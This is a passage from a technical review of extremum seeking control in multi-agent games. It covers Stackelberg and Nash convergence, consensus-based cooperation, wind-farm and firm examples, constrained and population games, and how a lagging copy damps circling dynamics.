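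In one simulation, four firms competed on price. Two started at their equilibrium prices, one started about 9 above, and one about 4 below. All four prices approached the equilibrium, where they range from about 35 to 43. With the chosen settings, no price could change by more than 1.5 per second, although profits were in the hundreds. In the 2012 paper's duopoly, a firm's estimate could have moved at up to 222 per second without a filter.

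The theorem doesn't fully explain this result. A rival's perturbation changes a firm's profit and therefore shifts the phase of the firm's cosine. Averaging is accurate only if this shift is small. Near the equilibrium, firm 2's perturbation shifts firm 1's phase by roughly six radians, almost a full cycle, so the frequencies of 24 to 44 radians per second are well below the range where averaging is reliable for this game.

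### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses its action knowing that the follower will respond with its best action, rather than taking the follower's action as given. If h(u_1) is the follower's best response to the leader's action u_1, the leader minimises J_L(u_1, h(u_1)).

*Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* shows that the bounded scheme can reach either equilibrium. Both players always use the same equations:

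du_1/dt = √(α_1ω_1) cos(ω_1t + k_1J_L),  du_2/dt = √(α_2ω_2) cos(ω_2t + k_2J_F).

Earlier work by four of the five researchers had shown convergence to the Nash equilibrium. The new paper changes only the settings. Its main example has the costs

J_L = ½u_1² + 2u_1u_2,  J_F = ½(u_2 − 2u_1 + 1.5)².

The follower's best response is h(u_1) = 2u_1 − 1.5. At the Nash equilibrium, the follower plays this response and the slope of the leader's cost in u_1, with u_2 held fixed, is zero, so u_1 + 2u_2 = 0. Solving the two equations gives (u_1, u_2) = (0.6, −0.3), where the leader's cost is −0.18.

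A leader that anticipates the response substitutes h into its own cost:

J_L(u_1, h(u_1)) = 4.5u_1² − 3u_1.

The minimum is at u_1 = 0.333, where the follower plays −0.833 and the leader's cost is −0.5. To see why the Nash leader doesn't move there, suppose it lowers u_1 from 0.6 to 0.5. If the follower stays at −0.3, the leader's cost rises slightly, to −0.175. If the follower responds by moving to −0.5, the leader's cost falls to −0.375.

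### Why speed decides between them

For the leader to follow the total slope of its cost, the follower has to respond within a single cycle of the leader's perturbation. The leader then measures how its cost changes when both actions move, and it doesn't need to know that a follower exists. Making the follower learn faster than the leader isn't enough, because if both learn slowly compared with both perturbations, each follows its own partial slope, and changing the rates doesn't change where those slopes are zero.

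A short calculation shows the transition. Near its best response, the follower closes the gap at the rate r = ½α_2k_2 ∂²J_F/∂u_2². For small perturbations, the leader then follows

∂J_L/∂u_1 + [r²/(r² + ω_1²)] h'(u_1) ∂J_L/∂u_2.

The players approach the Nash equilibrium when r is much smaller than ω_1, because the second term becomes negligible, and the Stackelberg equilibrium when r is much larger, because the factor in brackets is close to one. For values of r in between, they settle at a point that is neither equilibrium.

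The Stackelberg result therefore needs four separate speeds:

α_1k_1 ≪ ω_1 ≪ α_2k_2 ≪ ω_2.

From slowest to fastest, these are the leader's learning, the leader's perturbation, the follower's learning and the follower's perturbation. The simulations used the following values:

| Simulation | α_1k_1 | ω_1 | α_2k_2 | ω_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic game, Nash | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Quadratic game, Stackelberg | 0.02 | 10 | 50 | 707 |
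| Fish War, Nash | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 28 |
| Fish War, Stackelberg | 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 1,414 |

In the second row, r is 25 and the factor is 0.86. By this estimate, the players settle near (0.355, −0.79), slightly short of the Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader's cost there is about −0.498, so it gets almost the full benefit of leading.

The theorem guarantees semi-global practical convergence to the Stackelberg equilibrium. It assumes that the follower's cost is strongly convex in its own action, and that the leader's cost is strongly convex once the follower's response is substituted into it. The frequencies in the proof are far higher than those in the simulations. If υ is a small number that sets the permitted error, the proof requires

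ω_1 > C_1/υ²,  k_2 > e^(2c/υ)/(C_2α_2),  ω_2 > C_3 exp(2e^(2c/υ)),

where c and the C's are constants that depend on the game. With c = C_3 = 1, the bound on ω_2 is about 2.6 million for υ = 1 and about 10^47 for υ = ½.

The double exponential comes from worst-case estimates. Small errors in a differential equation can grow exponentially over time, and the proof allows for this twice, first when it replaces the follower with its best response and again when it averages the follower's perturbation. In the quadratic game, the follower's motion shrinks errors, so a frequency of 707 is enough in practice. The bound proves that suitable settings exist, but it doesn't help in choosing them.

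### The Fish War

The second simulation uses the fishing game that Li and Basar had solved using best responses, in which two countries fish from one stock. Its cost functions contain logarithms that are undefined when the countries catch too much, so the game violates the theorem's assumptions. The researchers argue that the mechanism should still work locally, and report that it converged to a neighbourhood of each equilibrium.

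| Equilibrium | Leader's catch | Follower's catch | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 0.39 |
| Stackelberg | 1.194 | 0.019 | 0.50 | 4.78 |

The follower's cost is zero at both equilibria of the quadratic game, so it loses nothing by following, but in the Fish War it loses almost its entire catch. The leader's settings are the same in both Fish War simulations, and only the follower's learning and perturbation are faster in the second, so the follower's own speed causes the loss.

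The Stackelberg run doesn't meet the paper's hierarchy, since α_2k_2 = 5 is below ω_1 = 20. The follower's actual rate r also depends on the curvature of its cost, which rises from about 10 at the Nash equilibrium to more than 20,000 at the Stackelberg equilibrium. At the Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower easily outpaces the leader's perturbation, but by the same formula it would also outpace its own perturbation, which invalidates the averaging.

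The Stackelberg equilibrium is also very close to the edge of the allowed catches. With the follower's catch fixed, the leader can raise its own by only about 0.002 before the follower's cost becomes undefined, but the leader's perturbation normally swings by 0.022. The countries therefore can't oscillate regularly around the equilibrium itself.

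## Agents with a common goal, from 2012

An engineer who owns all the agents usually wants to maximize their total payoff, not reach an equilibrium between them. A wind farm operator, for example, sells the power of the whole farm. Johnson and Fritsch assessed extremum seeking for wind farms in 2012. Menon and Baras (2014) proved in *Collaborative Extremum Seeking for Welfare Optimization* that agents who each measure only their own payoff can settle near a maximum of the sum if they exchange messages with their neighbours. The update rule is nearly the same, except that each agent multiplies its perturbation by an estimate of the team's payoff instead of its own.

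### Two firms, apart and together

Suppose two firms without costs sell the same good. Firm i produces u_i, and the price is 1 − u_1 − u_2, so the payoffs are

J_i = u_i (1 − u_1 − u_2).

If each firm demodulates its own payoff, firm 1 follows the slope 1 − 2u_1 − u_2 and firm 2 follows the slope 1 − u_1 − 2u_2. Both slopes are zero at the Nash equilibrium, where each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

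If both firms demodulate the sum W = J_1 + J_2 instead, the average system is

dû_i/dt = (k_i a_i²/2) ∂W/∂u_i = (k_i a_i²/2)(1 − 2û_1 − 2û_2).

The firms now settle at a total output of 1/2. If they start with equal outputs and adapt at equal rates, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/8. The slope of W in u_1 differs from the slope of J_1 in u_1 by ∂J_2/∂u_1 = −u_2, the loss to firm 2 per unit of extra output from firm 1.

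The firms earn a total of 1/4 at every pair of outputs that adds up to 1/2, so the team's optimum is a line, and where the firms stop on it depends on where they start. With equal rates, both outputs change by the same amount. Firms that start at 0.4 and 0.2 end at 0.35 and 0.15, where they earn 0.175 and 0.075. Firm 2 then earns less than it would at the Nash equilibrium. If the rates differ, the faster firm's output changes more. Moving along the line doesn't change the firms' total earnings, so they don't correct for it, and measurement noise can make the split wander while total output stays near 1/2.

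The scheme also depends on both firms following it. Suppose firm 2 goes back to demodulating its own payoff while firm 1 still follows the sum. Firm 2 keeps expanding its output, and firm 1 keeps cutting its own to hold total output at 1/2. Eventually firm 1 produces nothing and firm 2 earns the entire payoff of 1/4. The combined payoff is still at its maximum, so firm 1 can't detect the change from that alone.

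### When nobody measures the total

The simplest way to give agents the total is to measure it at one place and broadcast it. A wind farm can measure its power where it connects to the grid. A grid operator could measure the power flow at a substation and send the value of a single objective function to batteries and solar inverters, which adjust their active and reactive power to reduce it. One number per update is enough for any number of agents. But as the team grows, each agent's perturbation makes up a smaller part of the total, so it is harder to pick out from noise.

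Menon and Baras do without a central meter. Their agents use dynamic average consensus, a method by which the members of a network track the average of signals that each measures separately. Agent i keeps an estimate x_i of the team's average payoff and a correction λ_i. In its simplest form, with payoffs to maximise, the algorithm is

dx_i/dt = c [J_i − x_i − Σ_j (λ_i − λ_j)],

dλ_i/dt = c Σ_j (x_i − x_j),

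dû_i/dt = k_i μ_i x_i.

The sums run over agent i's neighbours, and c sets the speed of the consensus. Each agent does four things continuously:

1. It plays û_i + μ_i and measures its own payoff J_i.
2. It sends x_i and λ_i to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It moves x_i towards J_i, while the correction pushes x_i down if it is higher than the neighbours' estimates and up if it is lower.
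4. It multiplies x_i by its own perturbation and integrates the product.

The estimates x_i tend to the average payoff for two reasons. Summing the first equation over all the agents cancels the corrections in pairs, so the sum of the estimates approaches the sum of the payoffs. The corrections also stop changing only when neighbours' estimates are equal. For payoffs of 0.175 and 0.075, both estimates settle at 0.125, with λ_1 − λ_2 = 0.05. Using the average instead of the sum only divides the learning rate by the number of agents.

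The communication links must work in both directions and connect all the agents, directly or through others. The frequencies must satisfy the three conditions from the 2012 theorem for quadratic games. The theorem for agents with a common goal guarantees local exponential convergence to a neighbourhood of a maximum of W, and the consensus variables can start anywhere.

The consensus takes time to respond, like the plant in single-agent extremum seeking, so the perturbations have to be slower than the consensus, and learning slower still. The theorem also assumes that W curves downwards in every direction at the maximum, so it doesn't cover the two firms, whose optimum is a line.

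### What slow messages do

The two-firm game shows what happens if the consensus is too slow. Suppose both firms perturb at different frequencies close to ω. For small perturbations and slow learning, firm 1 then follows a positive multiple of

∂J_1/∂u_1 + θ ∂J_2/∂u_1,

where the weight θ depends on c/ω. A team needs θ = 1, and θ = 0 gives selfish play. Firm 2 follows the corresponding expression, and in the long run each firm produces 1/(3 + θ).

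| c/ω | θ | Output per firm | Payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.273 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | 0.429 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.338 | 0.110 |

With very slow messages, the firms end up close to the Nash equilibrium. At c/ω = 0.5 they do much worse, so poor communication can be worse than none. This happens because the exchange of corrections resonates with the perturbations, so the two estimates swing apart and each firm treats the other's loss as a gain.

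Menon and Baras varied the speed of the consensus over six orders of magnitude in a simulation of three wind turbines in a row. Each turbine chose its axial induction factor, the fraction by which it slows the wind at its rotor. A turbine's own power is highest when this factor is 1/3, whatever the others do, because in this model the wakes of other turbines only scale its power. But a turbine that slows the wind less leaves more wind for the turbines behind it.

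The learning succeeded when the consensus ran at least ten times as fast as the learning. The turbines then settled near the settings that standard optimisation software computed from the model. The last turbine stayed at 1/3, since it has no other turbine behind it. With very slow consensus, all three settled near 1/3, which is the Nash equilibrium and the usual setting in practice. The simulation ignored the time a wake takes to travel downstream. The turbines were 385 metres apart, so in a wind of 10 metres per second each change would take about 40 seconds to reach the next turbine.

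### Sharing slopes instead of payoffs

Agents can also use consensus to average their slopes. *Extremum Seeking Tracking for Derivative-free Distributed Optimization*, by Mimmo, Carnevale and colleagues (2021), does this for agents who must agree on one decision. Each agent keeps its own copy of the decision, and its cost depends only on that copy. At each step, the agent estimates the slope of its cost from one measurement, then exchanges its copy and its slope information with its neighbours.

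No agent's perturbation enters another agent's cost, so different agents may use the same frequencies. The guarantee is semi-global and practical, and every copy approaches the optimum at an exponential rate. Each agent's cost must be strongly convex, with a slope that doesn't change too abruptly. The network must again be connected with two-way links. A tracking variable must start at zero, whereas Menon and Baras allow any starting values in their consensus.

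This method doesn't suit a wind farm, because each turbine's power depends on the actual settings of the others, and the turbines can't each test a different set of settings for the whole farm at once. Sharing payoffs works better in such cases. *An Extremum-Seeking Controller for Distributed Optimization Over Sensor Networks* (Dougherty and Guay, 2017) extends payoff sharing to constrained problems by using consensus to estimate the network's constraints as well as its total cost.

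Agents with unknown dynamics need a further layer of control, which Liu, Krstić and Jiang add in *Extremum Seeking and Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Distributed Feedback Optimization*. Coordinators use extremum seeking to move each agent's target towards the team's optimum, and controllers learn to make the agent's output follow that target.

### Payoffs that make selfish agents cooperate

In a potential game, selfish agents already climb a common function, as the vehicles of Dürr and colleagues did. That function need not be the team's total. The two-firm game is a potential game with

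P = u_1 + u_2 − u_1² − u_2² − u_1u_2,

since ∂P/∂u_i equals ∂J_i/∂u_i for both firms. Selfish firms climb P to its maximum of 0.333 at the Nash equilibrium. At the team's symmetric optimum, P is only 0.313, although both firms earn more there.

A designer who controls the payoffs can make the total the potential. Dürr and colleagues point to the "wonderful life utility" of Wolpert, which pays each agent the group's total minus what that total would be without the agent. For firm 1, this gives

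W(u_1, u_2) − W(0, u_2) = J_1 − u_1u_2.

The firm receives its own income minus the loss it causes firm 2. The slope of its payoff is now 1 − 2u_1 − 2u_2, the same as the slope of W, so selfish extremum seeking leads to the team's optimum. Firm 2 no longer gains from the switch that let it take everything, because a firm that follows its own redesigned payoff also follows the total.

Someone still has to calculate the charge u_1u_2, which depends on both outputs. The mobile sensors in the earlier coverage task also had payoffs of this kind, and they could calculate them with help only from their neighbours.

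### Teams that compete

Plants owned by the same company cooperate, but the companies compete with each other. Control theorists call this an N-cluster game. Each cluster tries to maximise the sum of its members' payoffs, and at a Nash equilibrium no cluster can raise its sum by changing its own members' actions. Here an agent needs the total payoff of its own cluster rather than that of all agents.

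Four firms that face the price 1 − u_1 − u_2 − u_3 − u_4 show how the grouping changes the result:

| Grouping | Total output | Payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate firms | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Two teams of two | 0.67 | 0.056 |
| One team of four | 0.50 | 0.063 |

The payoffs assume that team members share production equally. As before, the game fixes only each team's total output.

Forming a team can lower its members' payoffs. If firms 1 and 2 join while firms 3 and 4 stay separate, the market has three competitors, and each produces 1/4 and earns 1/16. Firms 1 and 2 split their payoff, so each gets 0.031, less than the 0.040 it earned alone, while firms 3 and 4 get 0.063 each. Joint extremum seeking finds the pair's best reply, but the other firms respond by producing more.

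Ye, Hu and Xu (2021) designed a scheme, in *An extremum seeking-based approach for Nash equilibrium seeking in N-cluster noncooperative games*, for agents who can measure their own objectives but don't know the formulas for them. Xiao, Cai and Wei (2022) compare methods in *A distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking algorithm based on extremum seeking control*. They list this scheme's convergence as non-local and note that the agents keep oscillating at the end.

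Pang and Hu (2020) use random Gaussian perturbations in place of sine waves and have the agents track gradients within their clusters. If the game between clusters is strongly monotone, the actions converge to a neighbourhood of its unique equilibrium. The remaining error is proportional to the largest step size and the size of the perturbations. The four-firm example isn't strongly monotone when firms form teams, because each team has a line of equally good choices. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking of N-Coalition Noncooperative Games* applies extremum seeking to competing swarms of drones, whose members have second-order dynamics with disturbances and uncertainties.

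### Electricity use

Consumers on a grid may have a joint objective as well as private costs. Ye and Hu (2016), in *Distributed Extremum Seeking for Constrained Networked Optimization*, used a distributed extremum seeking scheme to control energy consumption. Mimmo and colleagues describe the scheme as based on saddle-point dynamics, in which agents move down the slope of their costs while a price-like variable rises as long as they exceed a shared limit.

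*Energy Management Considering Unknown Dynamics Based on Extremum Seeking Control and Particle Swarm Optimization* treats the same setting as something closer to a game with a leader and followers than to a team. A utility company sets the electricity price to maximise its own profit, and consumers use extremum seeking to reduce their own costs at that price. This process repeats over several stages.

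### Wind farms in simulation

Tests on wind farms have been more detailed. Ciri, Rotea and Leonardi (2017), in *Model-free control of wind farms*, compared selfish and coordinated extremum seeking in large-eddy simulations, which compute the larger turbulent motions of the air directly. Each turbine maximised its own power in the selfish version, while a nested scheme coordinated the controllers to maximise the farm's power in the other.

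Selfish and coordinated seeking both produced more power than turbines at their ideal design settings. In the simple model of Menon and Baras, selfish seeking cannot improve on those settings, but in the large-eddy simulations other settings were better for turbines standing in wakes. Coordination produced only slightly more power than selfish seeking and converged more slowly, so Ciri and colleagues recommend selfish seeking where the wind changes quickly and coordination where it is steady.

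In *Benchmarking Sequential Feedback Optimization for Wind Farm Power Maximization*, Huang and Grammatico (2026) compared extremum seeking with two methods that use a model of the airflow. They simulated nine 5-megawatt turbines in a square grid, with a steady wind of 8 metres per second. All three methods adjusted each turbine's thrust and its yaw, the angle between the rotor and the wind. A yawed turbine loses some power but pushes its wake to one side.

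| Method | Computing time per update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extremum seeking | 0.007 s | gain comparable to the others, with lasting oscillations |
| Sequential feedback optimisation | 0.28 s | highest final power |
| Model predictive control | 20.76 s | fastest initial gain, but lower final power than feedback optimisation |

Sequential feedback optimisation measures the farm's power and uses the model to estimate how that power depends on each setting. Model predictive control planned 200 seconds ahead and was too slow to run in real time, because the simulation needed a new decision every second. Huang and Grammatico suggest that extremum seeking tends to settle near a local optimum because it relies only on measurements.

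Extremum seeking needs little computing time, but here it would need steady wind for hours. The yaw perturbations had an amplitude of 2 degrees and frequencies between 0.006 and 0.014 radians per second, so a single cycle lasted between 7 and 17 minutes. The wind takes about 160 seconds to cross this farm at full speed, and if the perturbations were much faster, the yaw angles would change again before their effect reached the turbines downstream. Nine frequencies spread evenly over that range would be only 0.001 radians per second apart. The beat between neighbouring frequencies would then last about an hour and three quarters, and learning would have to be slower than that to average it out. The benchmark kept wind speed and direction constant throughout, but real farms can't count on that for hours at a time.

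### Wind farms in the laboratory and the field

Rotea, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-row extremum seeking for wind farm power maximization*, tested extremum seeking on twelve model turbines in a wind tunnel. The rotors were 20 centimetres across and stood in four rows of three. Six turbines adjusted their yaw, each with its own controller. Each controller received the combined power of its own turbine and one or two behind it in the same column.

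The controllers maximised the logarithm of this power. A turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, and the logarithm turns that factor into an added constant, which doesn't affect the slope. Engineers can therefore tune the controller at one wind speed and use it at others. To converge faster, the controllers estimated the slope by recursive least squares, a running fit to recent data, instead of by demodulation.

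Rotea and colleagues ran each of two arrangements six times. They also measured the farm's power over a grid of fixed yaw angles to find out how much it could be increased.

| Turbines that adjust | Cluster size | Final yaw angles | Mean gain | Best gain on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1 and 2 | 3 | −29° and −19° | 8.9% | about 9% |
| Rows 1 and 3 | 2 | −28.4° and −4.2° | 5.6% | about 9% |

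With rows 1 and 2 in control, the front turbines lost power but the farm came close to its best total. The clusters overlapped, so the second-row turbines appeared in two objectives, but this caused no visible conflict. A controller's objective can safely leave out turbines that its own turbine doesn't affect, such as those upstream. The front row's objective left out only the fourth row, which is three rows away.

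With rows 1 and 3 in control, all six runs ended near a local optimum with negative yaw angles, while the best settings had positive ones. Rotea and colleagues suggest, without proof, that the smaller clusters may be responsible. In this arrangement, a front turbine's controller did not account for the effect of the turbine's wake on the third and fourth rows. The six controllers were in effect playing a game with partly shared payoffs, and an equilibrium of such a game need not maximise the farm's total.

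The yaw angles settled within about a minute, while the wind crossed the diameter of a model rotor about 1,900 times. The same number of crossings would take more than eight hours for a full-size rotor of 126 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second. A full-size controller might need fewer crossings, because filters and motors also limited how quickly the models settled. But the choice of clusters depends on the wind direction, which was fixed in the tunnel and would change several times in eight hours at many sites.

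Field evidence is narrower. *Analysis of extremum seeking control for wind turbine torque controller optimization* (2024) cites field tests, published in 2016 and 2018, in which extremum seeking tuned the controller of a single research turbine, CART3 in Colorado, without coordinating it with other turbines.

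## Constraints and games that are not strongly monotone, from 2015

Most of the theorems described so far assume that players can choose any number as an action. But a turbine has a safe range of settings, and firms that share a pipeline can't send more through it than it can carry. Such limits are awkward in extremum seeking because the players constantly vary their actions. Limits that several players share also tend to destroy strong monotonicity, on which many of the convergence proofs rely. Researchers have therefore studied constraints together with merely monotone games, where gradient play can circle forever without converging.

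### Keeping a moving action within its limits

If a player's action u may not exceed 1 and its payoff is still rising at that limit, the estimate û climbs to 1. The action û + a sin(ωt) then exceeds the limit for half of every cycle.

Projection, which moves a forbidden point to the nearest allowed one, can stop the estimate at the limit, but the perturbation still pushes the action past it. If the limit is 1 and the perturbation has amplitude a, the player can hold the estimate at 1 − a to keep the action within the limit. This lowers its payoff by about a times the payoff's slope. Poveda and Teel (2025), in *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems*, simulate a projected scheme in which the best point drifts slowly in and out of a square. The estimate follows the best point without leaving the square, but the applied action swings by 0.01 around the estimate and can cross the edge.

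A player may also not know where the limit lies, and only be able to measure how far it has exceeded it. In another of Poveda and Teel's examples, the player ignores its payoff while outside the allowed set and moves in whichever direction reduces the violation. Once inside, it follows its payoff again. In simulation, the estimate entered the allowed set and then tracked the best point on its edge, where the player kept switching rapidly between the two rules. A minimum time between switches, or a different threshold for switching in each direction, would prevent this.

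### Population games

In a population game, a large population divides among a few strategies, and the shares u_1, …, u_n can't be negative and must add up to one. If an independent sine wave perturbs each share, the total doesn't stay at one. A designer can instead add a sine wave to one share and subtract it from another, which keeps the total fixed and still lets the designer find which of the two strategies has the higher payoff. The amplitude also has to shrink as a share approaches zero, so that the share doesn't become negative.

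The learning equations can respect the limits too. Poveda and Quijano (2015) brought extremum seeking to population games in *Shahshahani gradient-like extremum seeking*. The Shahshahani gradient measures a change in a share relative to the size of that share, and following it leads to the replicator equation of evolutionary biology:

du_i/dt = u_i (s_i − Σ_j u_j s_j),

where s_i is the payoff of strategy i. A strategy spreads if it does better than the population's average. No share can cross zero, because its rate of change vanishes there, and the rates add up to zero, so the total stays at one without projection.

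Poveda and Teel use rock-paper-scissors as their example. The payoffs are

J_1 = u_1(u_2 − u_3),  J_2 = u_2(u_3 − u_1),  J_3 = u_3(u_1 − u_2),

so s_1 = u_2 − u_3, and so on. The equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). (The review prints J_2 with the opposite sign, which would make (1/2, 1/2, 0) an equilibrium as well.) Under the replicator equation the product u_1u_2u_3 never changes, so the shares circle the equilibrium forever.

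Poveda and Teel use a different rule, which moves the whole population towards whichever strategy currently has the highest estimated payoff:

dû/dt = k(w − û),

where w puts everyone on that strategy. Suppose strategy 1 is the best. Then u_2 and u_3 both shrink at the rate k, and so does s_1 = u_2 − u_3. The same holds when another strategy takes over, so the highest payoff decays as e^(−kt). It is zero only at the equilibrium.

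In the simulation, k was 0.005, which gives a time constant of 200, and all three runs reached a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The perturbation frequencies were around 200,000, about 40 million times the learning rate, and few physical systems would allow so large a gap. The rule also needs someone to compare all three estimates, so the strategies can't be updated independently.

Because w jumps when the best strategy changes, the standard averaging theorems for smooth equations don't cover this rule. Poveda and Teel's framework does, since it allows rules whose direction changes abruptly. It also treats hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with jumps such as resets and changes of mode. Poveda and Teel call these schemes set-seeking because the schemes typically converge to a set rather than a single point.

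Their main theorem applies to rules that bring players to the solution set when the players know their slopes. If such a rule also meets some mild regularity conditions, players can use filtered estimates of the slopes instead and still converge, in the semi-global practical sense. When the allowed set is bounded, this holds from every allowed starting point. For the best-strategy rule, the theorem covers every merely monotone population game.

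### Limits that tie the players together

When a constraint involves several players' actions, the actions available to one player depend on what the others do. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, that satisfies all the constraints and from which no player can gain by switching alone to another action that still satisfies them.

If the two firms from the previous section, with payoffs J_i = u_i(1 − u_1 − u_2), share a pipeline that carries at most 0.6, they cannot each produce 1/3 as they would without it. When the pipeline is full, firm 1 cannot produce more, and the slope of its payoff in u_1 is 0.4 − u_1, so it gains nothing by producing less as long as u_1 is at most 0.4. The same is true of firm 2, so every split of the 0.6 from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.2) is a generalized Nash equilibrium.

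One of them can be selected with a multiplier λ, a price per unit of pipeline that rises while the firms exceed the limit and falls, though never below zero, while they are under it. Each firm subtracts λ from its slope. When the outputs and λ stop changing, 0.4 − u_1 = λ = 0.4 − u_2, so each firm produces 0.3 and λ is 0.1. Firm 1 would earn more at (0.4, 0.2), 0.16 instead of 0.12. An equilibrium in which everyone faces the same multiplier is called variational, and the methods below are all meant to find this kind.

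The multiplier behaves like an extra player with the payoff λ(u_1 + u_2 − 0.6). Because this payoff is linear in λ, the enlarged game isn't strongly monotone, even though the original one is. Krilašević and Grammatico (2020) give this as the main reason earlier extremum seeking schemes could not handle shared limits. Their paper, *Learning generalized Nash equilibria in multi-agent dynamical systems via extremum seeking control*, published in *Automatica* in 2021, was the first to solve the problem for players with nonlinear dynamics.

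### A coordinator that sets the price

Krilašević and Grammatico assume that the original game is strongly monotone and that the shared constraints are linear. Each player's own constraints must define a closed convex set. If the players control physical systems, those systems must settle exponentially when their inputs are constant. A central coordinator exchanges messages with every player.

For one shared limit, Σ_j A_j u_j ≤ b, the equations in payoff form are

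du_i/dt = P_i[u_i + γ_i(s_i − A_i λ) + d_i] − u_i,

dλ/dt = max(0, λ + γ_0[Σ_j A_j(u_j + 2 du_j/dt) − b]) − λ,

where P_i is projection onto player i's own limits, s_i is its estimated slope and d_i is its perturbation. The steps are:

1. Each player measures its payoff and tracks how fast its own action is moving.
2. It splits the change in payoff into two parts, dJ_i/dt = r_i + s_i du_i/dt. The first part comes from the other players' movements and the second from its own. An estimator fits r_i and s_i to recent data, much as a regression fits an intercept and a slope, so the scheme doesn't use demodulation.
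3. The player subtracts the price from its slope, adds the perturbation, projects the result and moves towards it.
4. The coordinator collects everyone's actions and speeds, updates the price and broadcasts it.

The perturbation sits inside the projection, so a player always heads for an allowed action and never breaks its own limits. The players may still exceed the shared limit on the way to equilibrium. If a payoff pushes a player hard enough against its own limit, the projection cancels the perturbation, and the player stops moving and can't estimate the slope of its payoff. The theorem assumes that every player keeps moving enough for its estimator to work, which excludes this case.

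The term 2 du_j/dt makes the coordinator respond to how the players' actions are changing. It comes from preconditioning, which here means measuring the distance to equilibrium in a way that mixes actions and multipliers. Preconditioning lets Krilašević and Grammatico prove convergence without requiring the enlarged game to be strongly monotone. The guarantee is semi-global and practical, and it extends to players with dynamics if those dynamics are fast enough.

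The scheme requires more information than ordinary extremum seeking because the coordinator sees every action. The estimator also needs care. An early chapter of Krilašević (2023), *Derivative-free Equilibrium Seeking in Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives a counterexample to a published method that relies on estimated output derivatives.

In the first simulation, four robots each looked for the source of a different signal in an area 32 units wide and 12 high. Each robot's cost was its squared distance from its source plus a small penalty for being far from the other robots. To stay in contact, no two robots could be more than 14 units apart horizontally or vertically. Three of the sources lay outside the area, and two were 28 units apart horizontally. With these costs, the robots seeking those two sources have equilibrium horizontal positions of about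 −5.2 and 8.8, as far apart as the limit allows.

Smaller and slower perturbations brought the robots closer to the equilibrium, but convergence became much slower. Krilašević and Grammatico plot in hours the time one robot needed to come within 1.5 units of its equilibrium position. Slower perturbations probably helped because the robots could follow their moving targets more closely.

The second simulation modelled a wind farm in which each turbine's induction factor had to stay between 0.1 and 1/3. Factors in neighbouring rows could differ by at most 0.03, so that the turbines would bear similar mechanical stress. Every turbine received the farm's total power as its payoff, so the equilibrium also gave the most total power possible within these limits.

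The turbines started from the usual setting of 1/3 and reached a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and did so again after each of two changes of wind direction. Each direction lasted 50,000 time units, which is almost 14 hours if the units are seconds, as the turbines' time constant of 10 suggests.

### Sharing only the price

Xiao and colleagues do without the coordinator. Each player keeps its own copy λ_i of the multiplier and exchanges only this number with its neighbours. The shared constraint is an equality, Σu_i = Σd_i, where player i knows its own d_i. In payoff form,

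dû_i/dt = k_i μ_i J_i − (k_i a_i²/2) λ_i,

dλ_i/dt = û_i − d_i − z_i − α Σ_j (λ_i − λ_j),

dz_i/dt = α Σ_j (λ_i − λ_j).

The sums run over each player's neighbours, and the initial values of the z_i add up to zero. As in the consensus scheme of Menon and Baras, the exchanges between neighbours bring the copies of the multiplier into agreement. These exchanges cancel when added over all players, so the average multiplier rises whenever total output is above the target.

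Players enforce their own limits by subtracting a multiple of any measured violation from their payoffs. If the multiple is large enough, the penalized payoff has the same optimum as the constrained problem. The player doesn't need a formula for the limit, but the perturbation can still push its action past the limit.

The amplitude a_i responds to changes in the player's payoff and fades to zero once the payoff settles, which removes the lasting oscillation. Both terms in the first equation contain a_i, so as the amplitude fades, the player also stops responding to the price and couldn't follow a later change in the market. The proof is also weak because it treats the amplitude as constant and requires k_i a_i² to stay above a positive threshold, but k_i a_i² eventually falls below that threshold as the amplitude fades.

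Xiao and colleagues tested the scheme on four firms, connected in a ring, that had to produce 16 units between them. Their outputs settled at an equilibrium without oscillating. The printed costs give outputs of about 5.47, 4.49, 3.51 and 2.53, slightly different from the stated 5.6, 4.5, 3.5 and 2.4. None of the firms' own limits binds at that equilibrium, so the simulation barely tests the penalties.

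The equality constraint also makes the equilibrium concept very weak. Once three firms' outputs are fixed, the fourth has only one allowed output, so no firm can deviate alone and every allowed division of the 16 units is a generalized Nash equilibrium. Only the common multiplier determines which of these is chosen. In this example it amounts to a payment of about 8.8 per unit, without which the firms would produce far less. The scheme relies on selfish firms acting as if they received that payment.

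### Why a lagging copy stops the circling

Take the circling game from the first section and move its equilibrium to (0, 0), so that J_1 = −u_1u_2 and J_2 = u_1u_2. Gradient play is

du_1/dt = −u_2,  du_2/dt = u_1,

so each player always moves in the right direction for the other's current action, but by the time it arrives the other has moved on.

As an illustration of the cure, give each player a second variable z_i that trails behind its action, and let the two attract each other with unit gain:

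du_1/dt = −u_2 + (z_1 − u_1),  du_2/dt = u_1 + (z_2 − u_2),  dz_i/dt = u_i − z_i.

The eigenvalues now have real parts of −0.134 and −1.866, or −1 ± √3/2, so the players spiral in. A full turn takes about 12.6 time units and cuts the distance to about a fifth of what it was.

The explanation uses half the sum of the squares of all four variables. The game leaves this quantity unchanged because it only rotates the actions, but the attraction reduces it at the rate |u − z|². Players who circle are always some way ahead of their copies, so the quantity keeps falling until they stop at the equilibrium.

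The copy is a form of memory, so the theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell on uncoupled rules doesn't exclude this one.

Attaching a copy slows convergence in games where gradient play already converges. If a player's slope is −u, the error shrinks at a rate of 1 under gradient play, but with a copy attached, the slower part of the error shrinks at a rate of only 0.38.

### From known slopes to measured payoffs

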